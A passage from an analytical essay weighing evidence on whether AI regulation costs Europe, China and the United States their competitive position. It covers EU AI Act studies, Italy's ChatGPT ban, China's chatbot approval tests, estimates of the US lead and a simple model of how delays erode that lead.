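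The App Association, a trade group, produced that survey. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that more than half of the association's funding came from Apple, which has fought the EU over several digital laws. In another survey the association published in February 2026, 58 percent of developers in the EU and the United Kingdom reported delays. TechRound's *Experts Comment* puts the average loss at €94,000 to €322,000 a year per firm. That would be a serious burden for a small company, but the AI Act's high-risk duties can't have caused these losses directly because they did not apply yet, and the survey also covered the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU.

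appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* asked start-ups what they expected from the law while it was still a draft. The appliedAI Initiative, which helps German companies adopt AI, ran the survey with start-up and AI associations in several countries. Of 113 start-ups, about a third thought their products would count as high-risk, and 16 percent were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development. This is useful evidence of anxiety, but considering a move costs nothing, and people who answer a survey about a proposed law have a reason to sound alarmed.

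ICLE, a law and economics research centre critical of many digital rules, complains that EU officials sometimes seem to have overlooked start-ups when they assessed the AI Act and other recent laws. But it calls the evidence that these laws harm start-ups "anecdotal".

### Products that came late

Europeans have had to wait for some American AI products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 and to the EU in July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Apple released its AI features for the iPhone in the United States in October 2024 but not in the EU until the following spring. Meta released its AI assistant in Europe about eighteen months after its American launch.

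The AI Act was not the main reason for any of these delays. Google and Meta had disputes about privacy, while Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to open its devices to competitors. Companies also have some choice about when to launch, and withholding a popular product puts pressure on regulators, so the length of a delay does not reliably show how long compliance takes.

Such delays mostly hurt European users rather than developers, unless developers build on the missing product. In 2024 Meta told Axios it would not offer its next models for text and images in the EU, and the licence it then published barred companies based there from using them. European start-ups therefore lost a free component that American start-ups could use.

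#### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy is an extreme case. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access on April 28 after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check. No other European country did the same, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours.

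Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days after the country's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Italians also began using tools for getting around internet blocks much more, which probably explains part of the recovery.

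*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, used daily data on more than 36,000 programmers. It found that experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while inexperienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The halving of output is therefore not a safe estimate of a ban's effect.

The effect on firms looks larger. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies with more to gain from generative AI did about 9 percent worse during the ban than those in other Italian companies. Losing a four-month-old chatbot for a few weeks seems unlikely to have destroyed so much value. Investors may have feared a lasting ban, or the two groups' shares may have performed differently for other reasons.

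The ban shows that users can work around a short national restriction on a service hosted abroad. It is much weaker evidence about rules on developers, who can't use a VPN to avoid a duty to test their models.

### Bradford's reply

Bradford argues that Europe was behind long before it had most of its digital rules. Amazon, Google and Facebook all started between 1994 and 2004, while GDPR took effect in 2018. Before then, the EU had a data protection law from 1995, but it also protected online platforms from much of the liability for what their users posted, as American law did.

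The gap in research spending also predates GDPR. Tomić and Dragičević report that European companies' spending on digital research stayed between 15 and 18 percent of the American level from 2010 to 2022, with no visible change in 2018, when GDPR took effect. If GDPR had caused much of the gap, the ratio should have fallen after that.

The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* summarises four other causes that Bradford offers. The EU's market is still divided by language, culture and national law, so a company that succeeds in Portugal has to adapt its product again for Poland. Start-ups depend on bank loans because venture capital is scarce, and banks avoid risky projects. Bankruptcy law favours creditors, so founders lose more when a company fails than they would in the United States. Skilled foreigners find it harder to get in, because the EU has no single visa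 that would let them work and move freely across its member states.

The tracker offers some support for the last of these. Europe trains proportionally more science and engineering graduates than the United States, but its share of the world's top AI researchers is only a fifth as large. But the American advantage may be shrinking. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

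#### Other causes do not make rules free

The four causes Bradford identifies do not rule out regulation as a fifth, and according to The Regulatory Review, she accepts that digital rules sometimes impede innovation. Digital rules can also add to one of her four causes, the fragmentation of the European market, because national authorities apply the same EU law differently. Italy, for example, was alone in blocking ChatGPT.

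Scarce capital also makes a given rule more harmful, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a start-up's money when the start-up has raised less. If such a start-up fails, the rule and the shortage of capital both caused the failure, and there is no correct way to calculate how much each contributed.

Three of the causes Bradford identifies are partly regulatory: bankruptcy law, immigration law, and the national rules that divide capital markets. So someone who says regulation holds Europe back may be right about the law in general but wrong about AI rules. The distinction matters for policy because repealing the AI Act would not make bankruptcy cheaper.

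Bradford also suggests that rules can encourage innovation, and gives the example of Apple, which responded to GDPR with a feature that lets people stop apps from tracking them. Apple gained an advantage in advertising because it kept access to data that its rivals lost. But Apple is American, so the European rule helped an American company.

### How much of the gap is about money?

Europe invests less venture capital in AI than the United States both because it has less to invest and because a smaller share goes to AI. Between 2020 and 2025, American venture capital came to €1.33 trillion, of which 34 percent went to AI, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). Europe's came to €252 billion, of which 18 percent went to AI. AI therefore received about €452 billion in the United States, roughly ten times the €45 billion it received in Europe.

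If Europeans had put the same 34 percent into AI, the gap would still have been more than fivefold, because Europe has so much less venture capital overall. AI rules can't explain why biotechnology or battery companies also lack investors. They could explain some of the difference between 18 and 34 percent, but so could the enormous sums that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other American companies attract. According to the OECD, the five largest deals accounted for about a quarter of the world's AI venture capital in 2025.

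The funding shortage is worst for growing companies. European investors provide most of the money for AI start-ups in rounds below €10 million but only 26 percent in deals above €25 million, where American and British investors are the main source. DeepMind's history fits this pattern. It is a leading AI laboratory, founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014, four years before GDPR took effect.

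The United Kingdom provides a rough check on the AI Act's effect because it has no equivalent law, although it kept GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU. It attracted nearly as much AI venture capital as the whole EU in 2025, with less than a sixth of the population. Lighter rules may have helped, but London was Europe's main financial centre long before the Act, and three deals made up about half of the British total.

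Japan has deliberately light AI rules and no fines for developers who ignore them. It still attracted only $1.1 billion in private AI investment in 2025, about a quarter of France's total, according to Stanford HAI. Light rules are not enough to create an AI industry. Private investment alone doesn't determine a country's AI output either. Chinese companies raised less of it than European ones but released far more notable models, with help from state funds that had put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms by 2023.

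### What the AI Act required, and when

Several studies have tried to measure the effect of the AI Act itself, but most of the law did not apply during the years they cover.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposed the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act entered into force, with almost no duties yet |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, began to apply |
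| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models began to apply |
| August 2026 | The Commission gained powers to enforce those duties, and most duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI began to apply |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, are due to apply |
| August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, are due to apply |

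The Digital Omnibus delayed the last two dates. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, no European developer had to comply with any part of the AI Act. Any effect the Act had before 2025 came from anticipation. Founders and investors may have avoided products they expected the law to burden.

Expecting a law can do harm before it takes effect, and can even do more harm than the law itself if people fear stricter rules than they get. The draft AI Act changed considerably between 2021 and 2024, so a founder in 2022 had to guess what the final rules would be. But this effect can fade once the rules are clear, so a study of the early years may be a poor guide to the long run.

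*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that the Act burdens American developers disproportionately, because they supply most of the EU's AI, and could weaken the United States against China. If so, the Act should narrow Europe's gap with the United States rather than widen it.

### Why the studies disagree

The most favourable result for the rules comes from Tomić and Dragičević, who attribute about 2 percent of the gap in research intensity to regulatory stringency. (Research intensity is a country's spending on research and development as a share of GDP.) They used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how strongly research intensity goes with six factors. The share of the gap that each factor explains is then roughly

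*b* × (*X*<sub>US</sub> − *X*<sub>EU</sub>) / (*Y*<sub>US</sub> − *Y*<sub>EU</sub>),

where *b* is the strength of the relationship, *X* the level of the factor and *Y* research intensity. Fragmented capital markets came out at 51 percent, the mix of industries at 48 percent and public research spending at 34 percent. Regulation came out at 1.7 percent, with a margin of error from −4.0 to 9.7 percent.

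The 2 percent figure is for product market regulation in general, such as obstacles to starting a business, and does not cover privacy or AI law. The gap it helps explain is in research across every field, including medicines and cars. The six shares add up to about 155 percent because the factors overlap, so they can't be read as parts of a single total. And if strict rules discourage venture capital, the method counts that loss under venture capital, not regulation. The finding is evidence against blaming red tape for Europe's general weakness in research, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the AI Act.

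Their patent data are more relevant. Applications for core AI patents in 2021 were 98 percent above the 2016–20 average in the EU and 79 percent above it in the United States. But the comparison includes no later year, and inventors had probably done much of the work behind those applications before the law was proposed that April. The EU was also funding AI research and chip factories at about the same time, and Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the law from that of the funding.

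They also dispute that Europe loses its AI talent to America. Between 2018 and 2022, European companies applied for more AI patents on work by inventors in the United States than American companies did on work by inventors in the EU. But the records list inventors by country of residence, so a Dutch researcher who moves to California counts as an inventor in the United States, and the data can't show the kind of emigration that worries Draghi.

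A student thesis from Milan reached a much less favourable conclusion. Its difference-in-differences analysis of more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023 found a significant fall in start-up formation in the EU relative to the United States after April 2021. The result held in several checks, including comparisons with the rest of the world. GDPR's effect was slight and brief by comparison. The thesis attributes the fall to uncertainty and expected compliance costs, and suggests it may be temporary.

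This is the most direct evidence that the AI Act discouraged European founders, but either of two other events around the same time could have widened the gap in new companies without any law. Worldwide venture investment in AI fell by about half between 2021 and 2023, according to the OECD, and Europe may have suffered more because it depends on foreign investors for large deals. ChatGPT then set off a boom centred on San Francisco. The start-up data also came from Crunchbase, a commercial database that often adds young companies late. If it adds American start-ups sooner than European ones, the most recent years would look worse for Europe than they were.

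In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) compared medical device approvals, new patents and venture funding for AI in healthcare before and after the Act's announcement. Over the six years they studied, they mostly found no lasting, statistically significant change. The exception was in OECD data, where average levels differed between EU and other countries, though that difference alone doesn't show that the Act caused it.

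A null result is unsurprising in this industry. Medical devices already needed approval before the AI Act, so the law adds less regulatory burden for their makers than for companies selling hiring software. Devices also take years to develop, so many devices approved soon after the announcement were probably well under way before it. Because few are approved each year, a moderate fall in approvals could also go undetected.

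The three studies could all be right about what they measured. If the Act's announcement reduced the number of new AI start-ups by 15 percent, and start-ups filed a tenth of AI patents, patents would fall by only about 1.5 percent, too little to notice in a field where applications are nearly doubling. Medical companies, already used to regulators, might not react at all. Large companies would go on as before, but the country would lose some young companies whose value might not become clear for a decade.

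### How much could the rules explain?

The privacy studies can be used to set a rough upper limit on how much Europe's rules explain. The early estimates of GDPR's effect on the number and size of venture deals together imply that European start-ups lost about half their funding. Some later estimates are smaller, but if digital rules had this effect on AI start-ups throughout 2020 to 2025, European AI companies would have raised about €90 billion without them, instead of €45 billion. Even €90 billion is only a fifth of the American total.

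Doubling investment would be a great gain for Europe, so this calculation doesn't show that the rules are harmless. It might also leave out losses that build up over time, since successful founders often become the next generation's investors. But the rules could explain most of the gap only if they were far more damaging than any of these studies has found.

The calculation could still leave out the loss of a single leading company. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, raised €1.7 billion in one funding round in 2025, about as much as hundreds of ordinary start-ups. But even without the rules, another company like it would have needed several billion euros within a few years, and in Europe it would probably have had to raise most of it from American investors.

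## China regulated AI and caught up

China, like Europe, regulated AI, but it gained ground while Europe trails. If Sheehan is right that China gained ground under "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations", then the third premise of the competitiveness argument, that the rival faces no comparable burden, is false as stated. But the Chinese rules may be lighter than they look, and China might have advanced faster without them.

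### The rules in order

China has no general AI law like Europe's, but it has issued a series of narrow rules, most of them from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, traces the first ones to the Communist Party's fear that recommendation algorithms would replace official top stories with personalised ones.

| In force | Subject | Main duties |
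|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register the algorithm, let users switch off personalisation, spread "positive energy" |
| January 2023 | Deepfakes | Label synthetic media, check users' real names |
| August 2023 | Generative AI | Pass a security assessment and register before offering certain services to the public |
| September 2025 | Labelling | Put visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content |
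| November 2025 | Safety standard for generative AI | Meet set pass marks for training data and answers |
| Issued April 2026 | AI companions | Address risks such as emotional dependence |

Parts of the 2022 rule, such as the duty to spread "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. But the rule created the registry that the CAC later adapted for chatbots and gave officials practice dealing with AI companies. A University of Cologne blog post calls the companion rule the first national regulation of its kind. Enforcement intensified in late 2025, according to *China TMT* (2025), an update from the law firm Bird & Bird.

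### How a chatbot gets approved

The 2023 rule has affected developers most. It requires an assessment of services that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. The detailed tests come from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a document from the national committee on cybersecurity standards. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together the rest from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. It runs roughly as follows:

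1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. It screens its training data. It samples each source before and after collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Staff then check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.
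3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and copyright infringement.
4. It puts at least 1,000 of those questions to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
5. It tests what the model refuses to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted ones include questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.
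6. It submits the results and gives officials test accounts so that they can question the model themselves. If they are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again.

Companies reportedly prepare far more questions than the minimum. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the CAC wanted 20,000 to 70,000.

A developer that tests its own model properly should be able to predict whether the model will pass the written part of the test. With a sample of 1,000 questions, a model that answers acceptably 92 percent of the time will pass about 99 times in 100, while one that does so 88 percent of the time will pass about 3 times in 100. The officials' own questioning is harder to predict. The lawyers told Bit Wise that the procedure kept changing and that one company's experience could differ from another's.

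Scholars disagree about whether China's registration requirement amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Sheehan as saying that regulators treated it that way, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Angela Huyue Zhang, the legal scholar who considers China's AI regulation lenient, reported that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Bit Wise's findings are closer to Sheehan's description, since officials could test a public chatbot before its launch and keep it offline, although the company could always try again.

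### What approval costs

For *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a reporter for the newsletter ChinaTalk posed as a student start-up and asked online sellers for help with registration. The sellers quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000) for the paperwork. The review usually took another two to five months, and a company that failed might not launch for a year. Some local governments offer registered companies subsidies worth far more than the fee, but a start-up can't count on getting one.

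Delay is therefore the main burden, as it was for American satellite exporters. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for permission when the rule was new, and that others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses of AI.

Approvals then sped up. The CAC had registered 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). By the end of February 2026 it had registered 796, according to Digital Policy Alert. The average rose from about 20 registrations a month in 2024 to about 35 a month since. These totals don't show how long each company waited, and the government doesn't publish unsuccessful applications.

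In Sheehan's account, the rules did not cause the catch-up, and talent, capital and computing power matter far more than policy. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and money to build large systems. The same factors explain why American developers regained some of their advantage in the year before June 2026, since they have much more capital and computing power. (Kyle Chan, who testified to a congressional committee in April 2026, similarly argued that distillation does not fully explain China's progress.)

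Sheehan also credits the way China regulates, which officials call "small, fast, flexible". Each rule reuses tools from earlier ones, and companies help write the technical standards that settle the details. Regulators who knew little about algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with developers, which made enforcement more reasonable.

### Is the burden as heavy as it looks?

The Chinese tests mainly check what a model says rather than what it can do. TC260 tells companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for models helping with biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. According to ChinaTalk, leading Chinese models have done poorly on outside tests of such dangers, and regulators have reacted little. A developer can therefore make its model as capable as it likes, provided it controls the answers. A rule that held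 back models because of their abilities would affect frontier development more directly, and China's experience provides little evidence of how such a rule would affect a country's lead.

The 2023 rule also exempts research and products that the public can't use, so a laboratory can train its next model while officials test the last one. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad while they wait. Developers don't seem to need a new registration for every model. DeepSeek has released many models but appears only three times on a list of more than 6,000 filings, according to ChinaTalk.

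China may enforce its AI rules less strictly than they are written. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which kept the 90 percent pass mark. CSET, the American research centre that translated it, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

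Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and sees the leniency as strategic. The Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little interest in restraining them. In Zhang's view, the 2023 rule offers the public little protection, and its real purpose was to signal to investors, courts and officials that Beijing wanted the industry to grow. Zhang also warns that this leniency could let dangers build up until they cause accidents.

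Zhang has good evidence that the rule does little to protect the public, but such a rule can still burden companies heavily. A developer that spends months teaching a chatbot what not to say about Taiwan carries that burden even if no user is any safer. So Zhang and Sheehan could both be right that China is lenient about copyright, privacy and discrimination and that its developers have a heavier burden than American ones.

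Protection from foreign competitors offset some of that burden. In early 2023 Chinese authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT, and that summer Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store, as Zhang notes. Chinese developers had to pass the tests, but meanwhile they didn't have to compete at home with the strongest American products. An American safety rule would not protect American developers in this way unless it drove foreign products out of the market.

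Some of these reasons for discounting the Chinese burden also apply to American proposals. Someone who calls the Chinese rules harmless because they affect only public releases can't also claim that a similar American rule would make the United States lose its lead.

### The crackdown on internet platforms

China's government has also badly harmed its own technology companies. In early November 2020, financial regulators published draft rules on small loans, and the next day the authorities suspended the stock market launch of Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology company. About a week later, the antitrust authority published draft guidelines for online platforms. Over the next two years, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry.

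According to Zhang, the campaign cut the market value of large Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion and deterred people from investing in consumer technology or starting new businesses. Not all of the fall in market value was due to regulators. Technology shares fell around the world in 2022, and China also had lockdowns and a property crisis. Part of Alibaba's value may also have come from the monopolistic practices it was fined for, in which case losing it would not have made China less innovative.

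The evidence on start-ups is weaker. Zhang relies on reports that venture capitalists had become hesitant and founders were holding back, but these reports date from 2023, when the whole economy was in trouble. The caution lasted, however. Venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which blames slow growth and geopolitical tension as well as regulatory scrutiny. DeepSeek's R1 model stunned the American industry that same quarter. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and did not depend on venture capital, which suggests that a country's AI capability can grow even while venture investment falls.

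The crackdown may have slowed China's response to ChatGPT, because it weakened some of the companies best able to train large models and was only just ending when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But it can't explain why OpenAI was ahead to begin with. OpenAI had already published GPT-3, the model family from which ChatGPT developed, in mid-2020, some months before regulators stopped Ant's launch.

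The main difference between the crackdown and the AI rules was that companies could not predict the crackdown. A chatbot developer knows it needs 90 percent on a test it can practise, whereas Ant's investors learned of the new lending rules one day before the company's stock market launch was suspended. This fits the evidence from medical devices and genetically modified crops, where companies coped better with demanding criteria than with unclear ones. The crackdown is therefore a poor guide to any harm from an American law that gives developers written duties and months to prepare.

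### Beijing fears falling behind too

China has its own version of the competitiveness argument, which has also changed the country's rules. In late 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and a month later ChatGPT appeared. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe Chinese commentators asking why China was not producing such breakthroughs, five years after its government launched a national AI plan.

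The CAC's first response was still strict. Its April 2023 draft would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, which the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible for a language model. Scholars objected publicly, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, released three months later, required reasonable effort instead of a guarantee and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content. It also narrowed the security assessment from all public services to those that could sway public opinion, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

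The state's economic planning agency signed the final rule directly after the CAC, which suggests that growth had become a higher priority. Beijing also put off a general AI law. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who helped draft TC260's testing document, expressed the prevailing view in the title of an article, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

The Carnegie Endowment sees a cycle in which Beijing loosens its control of technology companies when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. The crackdown came when Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and many in the party believed that strict rules would not slow them down. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, officials reportedly began screening its potential investors, and some of its employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. The cycle is a plausible reading of eight years of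 policy, but policy has changed direction only a few times, and until 2025 the economy changed along with China's confidence, so it could also explain the shifts.

Chinese state media present the country's record as a balance between developing AI and governing it. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese industry analyst says that China is doing both in parallel, while other experts criticise Americans for treating AI as a contest with one winner. But the history of the 2023 rule shows that Beijing has made the same trade-off between control and speed that it criticises in Washington.

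#### Controls on exporting Chinese AI

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

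A government has little reason to restrict exports of a technology in which it is far behind, so the draft fits the Carnegie Endowment's cycle. As with American satellites, the cost would fall on the country's own sellers. The draft would affect China's share of foreign markets more than the capability of its best models. The exemptions limit even the loss of market share, because much foreign use of Chinese AI depends on models that anyone can download.

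### Would China have been faster without its rules?

China's AI companies would probably have advanced somewhat faster without the rules, at least in 2023. Companies waited months to release products, and some left the field. One of those that turned to industrial AI might have become another DeepSeek. But comparing strict years with lenient ones would not show how much faster China would have advanced. If Beijing tightens its rules when its companies are doing well, strict rules and fast progress will tend to appear together even if the rules only do harm.

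China's reviews take two to five months, but the wait seems to fall mainly on a company's first public service, and research continues in the meantime. A shortage of advanced chips may also have held developers back more than the reviews did. If a laboratory has to wait for chips anyway, a review at the same time adds little delay. Supporters of the competitiveness argument could still say that Chinese models trail American ones by some months and might already have drawn level without the rules. That argument would be strong if every new model had to wait two to five months before its developer could use it.

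The current American lead also already includes any delay that China's rules have caused. Suppose the lead is six months, and two of those months exist because China's rules slow its best models. A new American rule that delayed the frontier by one month would still cut the lead to five. China's regulation would offset that loss only if it kept slowing Chinese developers further each year, or if Beijing added new rules in response.

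If the Carnegie Endowment is right that China regulates AI more when its leaders feel confident and less when they feel behind, a smaller American lead might make Beijing more willing to regulate. But Beijing might equally see an American slowdown as a chance to get ahead and loosen its rules, as it did in 2023, when catching up seemed urgent.

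## How long a lead lasts and what a delay would cost

How much a delay matters depends partly on the size of the lead. Estimates of the lead made in 2026 range from about two months to ten. David Sacks's figure, which Moriarty reported in June, is six to nine months.

### How far ahead is the United States?

One of the smallest and most recent estimates puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find when a publicly available closed model first matched them. On December 3, 2026, the top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

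Other researchers ran different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses the research group's own general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses its separate cybersecurity index. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on short hacking tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. CAISI, an American government centre, ran the tests in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The post *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

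| Test | Model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | Raschka |
| General index, average for early 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI |
| Simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Barry |
| US government tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | NIST |
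| Public benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

Much of this spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in CAISI's tests and five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but only 2.2 months behind on a general index from Artificial Analysis. Developers can train a model on the kinds of questions in public benchmarks, which may be why the gap is nearly twice as large on private ones.

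The American models also seem to have an advantage on long tasks. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with a four-month-old American model until step 11, then stalled. AISI considers this weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. But customers increasingly pay for long, independent work, so the larger figure may be closer to the lead that matters commercially.

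The measured lag also depends on the date of the count, because a model falls another day behind every day until its country releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23. By that earlier date, a Chinese company had matched Claude Fable 5.1 in about seven weeks. The lag of open-weight models can therefore overstate China's lag, especially if Chinese developers have begun keeping their best models closed, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) suggests.

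None of these estimates includes models that developers have not released publicly. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so nobody outside the companies can say whether counting all unreleased models would widen or narrow the American lead.

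Differences in scores are harder still to interpret. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on an American and British hacking test in July 2026, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. That 44-point gap could represent a few months of progress or several years. Abiri argues that leads don't last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Abiri is right that rivals soon match any particular American model, but China had still not drawn level at the end of 2026 because the United States kept releasing better ones.

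### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose one country leads another by *L* months and both progress at the same speed. If a rule delays the leader once, by *d* months, the lead falls to *L* − *d*. It stays there, because the leader goes back to its old speed and not to a faster one. If a rule slows the leader permanently by a share *s*, the lead after *t* months is

*L* − *st*,

measured in months of progress at normal speed. A permanent slowdown eventually uses up any lead:

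| Effect on the leader | A six-month lead | A three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One-month delay, once | Falls to 5 months | Falls to 2 months |
| 5% slower | Gone after 120 months | Gone after 60 months |
| 10% slower | Gone after 60 months | Gone after 30 months |
| 20% slower | Gone after 30 months | Gone after 15 months |
| 50% slower | Gone after 12 months | Gone after 6 months |

A one-month test before every release makes each release a month late, but the delays don't accumulate if the developer trains its next model during the test. If the developer can't start the next model until the test is over, they do accumulate. A laboratory that needs four months to build a model would then need five, making it 20 percent slower. So a rule that requires a month-long approval process before training could use up a six-month lead in two and a half years, while a month-long review before release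 would shorten the lead by one month at most.

Disclosure rules slow a developer permanently, but only slightly. The highest estimate for complying with New York's original bill in its first year was 2,810 hours, about 0.1 percent of the working time of 1,500 people. If research slowed by the same proportion, a six-month lead would last about 500 years. Limits on training data or computing power could slow a laboratory far more. It is harder to tell whether liability would cause a one-time delay or a lasting slowdown, since a lawsuit might stop one product once, while the fear of lawsuits could slow every project.

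#### If the follower copies

The calculation changes if the follower depends on the leader. Let *c* be the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying. Slowing the leader by *s* then slows the follower by *cs*, and the lead after *t* months is

*L* − *s*(1 − *c*)*t*.

If half of China's progress came from copying American models, a 10 percent American slowdown would take ten years to erase a six-month lead, rather than five. If all of China's progress came from copying, it would never catch up. After a single delay, a follower that copies would gain ground for a while because it would still be learning from older models. It would lose that ground once it ran out of new models to copy.

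The main dispute about *c* concerns distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). Chhabra (2025) told the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Chinese laboratories use it to stay "right on our heels". Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which would benefit if the government stopped competitors from copying its models.

In autumn 2026, American developers strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese companies then released little of note for about two months. Some people took this as proof that the Chinese companies had depended on copying. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro refuted them, because it cut the gap between the best open and closed models on one index from 12 points to 3 despite the new defences. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, credits the improvement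 in its previous model, K3, to new designs. But it could have collected outputs from American models before the defences went up, or found ways around them. The episode makes it unlikely that Chinese progress comes entirely from copying, but it doesn't show how much of it does.

### What else moves the lead

#### Chips and electricity

Computing power is the largest American advantage. Only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, roughly a seventh of the American share, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A sevenfold advantage is worth fewer months than one might expect, because AI developers' resources grow so fast. The amount of new computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms make the same hardware about six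 times as effective each year. Together, these trends multiply what developers can do by about 15 each year. A country with a seventh of the computing power would therefore reach any given level after

log 7 / log 15 ≈ 0.72 years,

or about nine months. This assumes that both countries have the same algorithms and use the same share of their computers for training, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Still, the result is close to the larger estimates of the lead.

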